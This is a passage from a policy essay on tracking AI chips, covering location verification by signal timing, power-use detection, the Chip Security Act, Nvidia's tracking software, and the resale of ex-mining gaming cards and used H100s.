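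Reports on bulk buyers would be more useful. Someone who wants 5,000 used RTX 3090s for an AI project may have to buy them from hundreds of sellers, none of whom has sold enough to attract attention. A platform could easily add up one customer's purchases, although a buyer, like a seller, could use several accounts.

### Timing a chip's reply

The leading method of location verification relies on the time a signal takes to travel. As Transformer explains, a "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be at most

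200,000 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres

of cable away. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would stretch the limit only to 1,500 kilometres.

A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. The method can therefore show that a chip is close to a server but not that it is far away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy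 to fake.

Transformer cites estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. Together, the servers would cost $2.5 to $12.5 million a year, and the higher figure is about the price of 500 H100s. A test with H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, so the cost could be lower. These estimates exclude the cost of the inspectors who would have to visit when a chip failed to respond.

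*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, judges software-only methods feasible and relatively cheap. It recommends combining them with a central registry, because a measured location is suspicious only if somebody knows where the chip is supposed to be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, deals with resale most directly. It recommends making a single body, such as the US export-control agency, the chip designers or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several changes of owner. CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

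Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* questions whether tracking can work at scale. It also argues that a location means little without context. An inspector who knows only that a chip is in Singapore can't tell whether an American firm is using it for cloud services or a middleman linked to China is using it to train models. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone, but it is weaker against CSET's plan, in which inspectors follow up the leads.

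None of this helps with the cards from the mining boom. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip. Nvidia's H100 has one, but Nvidia has not advertised one for its gaming cards of that time. Those cards do report an identification number, but a program on another computer could repeat that number, and the server might then be timing that computer instead of the card. The owners would also have to install new software and leave their PCs on.

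Nvidia could build the location check into future gaming cards. Unlike a serial label, the check would still work after the chip was moved to another board, because the key would be in the chip. A workshop could load altered firmware that never answers the check, and since home PCs are off for much of the day, a missing answer would be weak evidence of tampering. The check would also require someone to track the locations of millions of people's computers.

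### Electricity and heat

Looking for physical signs is the only one of the four methods that resale and rebuilding do not weaken, because a power meter registers a card's consumption whoever owns it and whatever board its chip is on. Running 5,300 RTX 3090s, which match about 760 H100s on paper, takes roughly 1.9 megawatts before cooling, as much as 1,500 average American homes. A power company would be very unlikely to miss that much demand from a previously empty warehouse. Malaysia's national power company has found thousands of illegal mining sites, mainly by looking for stolen electricity.

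The electricity meters already exist, so the main work is checking false alarms. Bitcoin machines, Pearl miners and ordinary data centres all draw steady power around the clock, and somebody has to visit the site or ask for its records to tell them apart. The method also fails for small groups of cards, because a PC with six RTX 3090s draws about 2.1 kilowatts, no more than a large electric heater.

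### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By November, Congress was considering it and two other chip measures for the annual defence bill (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text of the defence bill could appear within days. As of 5 December the Act is not law.

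The most detailed recent wording is an amendment that one of the Act's sponsors offered to the House defence bill in June: Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The final bill may differ. Under the amendment, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be any of these:

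- regular inspections or stocktakes at the approved site
- regular statements by a trusted company that it still has all its chips
- timed signals from a landmark server
- another method that the department considers reliable

The amendment excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". It would therefore not cover the gaming cards that mined ether or the RTX 4090, although the US restricts that card's export to China. As with the export rules, it is unclear how this wording applies to an RTX 3090 that a workshop has rebuilt for servers.

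The Act covers second owners of data-centre chips if they are abroad. If a company in Malaysia sold H100s to another Malaysian company, that would be a transfer within a foreign country, and the chips would need a mechanism. The trusted-company option would often end with such a sale, because it requires the company to keep control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Chips inside the United States are exempt, so an American cloud company could sell its old H100s to a dealer in Texas without any duty under the Act. The duty would begin when the dealer exported them.

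The amendment also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's location and "current end-user", and require sellers and distributors to supply the information. This would in effect be a chip registry, though only for chips abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the record is optional. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, was discussing the committee's March version, but the June amendment has the same weakness. Rehman also notes that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. The deadline for the first mechanisms was 180 days in the original bill and is now a year.

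The chip industry has fought the Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. The industry also worries that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips and buy Chinese ones, even if the technology works. The amendment tries to address this by not calling for kill switches or hardware changes.

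### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia announced an expanded export-compliance programme on 30 November 2026. Under it, the company will require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the software uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if each of those were as fast as four H100s, together they would provide only about 1% of the world's AI computing. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not given a start date for the requirement.

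The programme covers data-centre chips, not gaming cards. Its effect on second owners is less clear. The requirement applies to neoclouds, so one that bought used H100s might have to run the software on them, while a university or factory that bought the same chips would not. Nvidia also has more influence over a company that wants its next generation of chips than over one that only buys old chips second-hand.

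### The dispute over gaming cards

The Asterisk essay is a good statement of the view that only data-centre chips need tracking. Its definition of advanced AI chips excludes gaming chips, even those of similar power, because they exchange data with other chips more slowly. Its registry would record every second-hand sale of an H100 but would not include the RTX 3090. The author hopes for light rules that affect only the largest AI projects, which few companies can afford.

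The essay also considers whether people could get around such rules by training a model on many scattered computers. The author estimated that 10,000 MacBook Pros could train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in about a month. The laptops would cost $24 million, while the original training probably cost $4 to $12 million. Alternatively, 600,000 volunteers could lend their laptops for a night. The essay concludes that scattered training will probably remain inefficient, and that governments could probably detect it by "standard intelligence", since it would take either a great many people or a lot of money.

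The policy memo *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance* is more critical of minimum thresholds. It argues that limits such as a total processing performance of 4,800 are easy to evade, because a developer can distribute the work across clusters of weaker chips. It recommends that makers register AI chips and that owners report transfers, which would include second-hand sales, and it sets no minimum. The memo doesn't propose registering gaming cards, but its objection applies to them because all the gaming cards that mined ether are below 4,800.

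Prime Intellect's work and *Protocol Models*, both on training over slow connections, have since strengthened the memo's case. How much this matters depends on how much speed the cards lose when they work together. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An average ex-mining card does about 19 trillion operations a second at the precision that training needs. The table shows how many cards it would take to reach the EU's threshold in 90 days.

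| Share of paper speed achieved | Cards needed | Power at 150 watts a card |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 225,000 | 34 megawatts |
| 10% | 680,000 | 100 megawatts |
| 3% | 2.3 million | 340 megawatts |

The first row would be a good result even for a well-run data centre. The last row is closer to what the cluster of old V100s achieved when running a large model. Even 225,000 cards is about what 14,000 average miners owned together, and most of the cards have too little memory for this work without elaborate software. A project that openly recruited the owners would be easy to notice, while a secret one would have to buy the cards, which would cost $45 million at $200 each.

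Anyone who could make training on scattered cards work would prefer newer gaming cards to ex-mining ones, because the newer cards are faster and have more memory. If the memo's argument justifies tracking gaming cards, it justifies starting with the tens of millions that shops sell every year rather than with ex-mining cards, which have no records.

A government could avoid most of the burden by requiring registration only from someone who operates more than, say, 1,000 gaming cards, new or used. The US rule of November 2026 already adds up the computing power in a data centre, but it counts only controlled chips. Counting gaming cards as well would cover warehouses without affecting gamers, though it would still miss a network of volunteers with one card each.

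### Will data-centre chips go the same way?

Companies will eventually replace the millions of H100s and similar chips they have bought since 2022. Nvidia says the old chips will be put to new uses, such as running finished models instead of training new ones. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, disputed this in December 2025 in CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He was asking whether companies were overvaluing their chips in their accounts, but his answer also bears on who will own the chips next.

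Kshirsagar argued that the market for used chips is too small. Nvidia's data-centre sales exceeded $115 billion a year, far more than the likely buyers of old chips could absorb. Buyers also need power, cooling, networking and expertise, and most firms with all of those already own AI chips, so the potential buyers and sellers are largely the same companies. As evidence, he cited the fall in the H100's rental price from more than $8 an hour to $2.10 by 17 December 2025, when the older A100 rented for $1.35. He expected old chips to sell, but at low prices.

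Seven months later, the trading platform Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported that AI startups, cloud providers and other businesses had made requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. This suggests more demand than Kshirsagar expected, but the figures come from a company promoting its own service, and the requests may not have led to sales. They also came mostly from the kind of firm he described. Compute Exchange's chief executive, Carmen Li, founded Silicon Data, which supplied his rental prices.

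Used data-centre chips differ from ex-mining cards in several ways that affect their records.

| | Ex-mining cards in 2022 | Used H100s and A100s in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Perhaps a million people and firms | Mostly companies; five owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 |
| Value of one chip | $897 for an RTX 3090, less for most others | $10,000 to $40,000 when new, less when used |
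| Size of a sale | Often a single card | Often hundreds or thousands of chips |
| Contract | Often none | Normally a written one |
| US licence needed to resell to China | Normally no | Yes |

A company that pays millions of dollars for used chips will normally want a contract and a list of serial numbers. The neocloud CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against its Nvidia chips, and its lenders want to know that the chips still exist. Compute Exchange matches buyers and sellers and helps with logistics, so it should know where a shipment went. None of these firms has to give its records to a public registry, but there are far fewer of them to ask than there were miners.

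Export law places a legal duty on owners of restricted chips that most miners never had. A used H100 is as fast as a new one, so it remains under export control, and the duty applies to its second and third owners as much as to its first. A licence application creates a record of the intended buyer, but smugglers avoid applying. Records of ex-mining cards are missing mostly because nobody had a reason to keep them, whereas some people have a strong reason to falsify records of restricted chips.

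The two groups will become more alike over time. Cao and colleagues valued V100s at $60 each, less than many old gaming cards, although the chips had cost thousands of dollars when new. The V100 is also too slow to be covered by the current export limits on data-centre chips, so a seller can normally ship one to China as freely as an RTX 3080. The H100 is about eight times as fast as the V100 and will stay above the limits unless the US raises them. If its price ever falls to $60, a seller would still legally need a licence to export even one, and many sellers would probably not apply.
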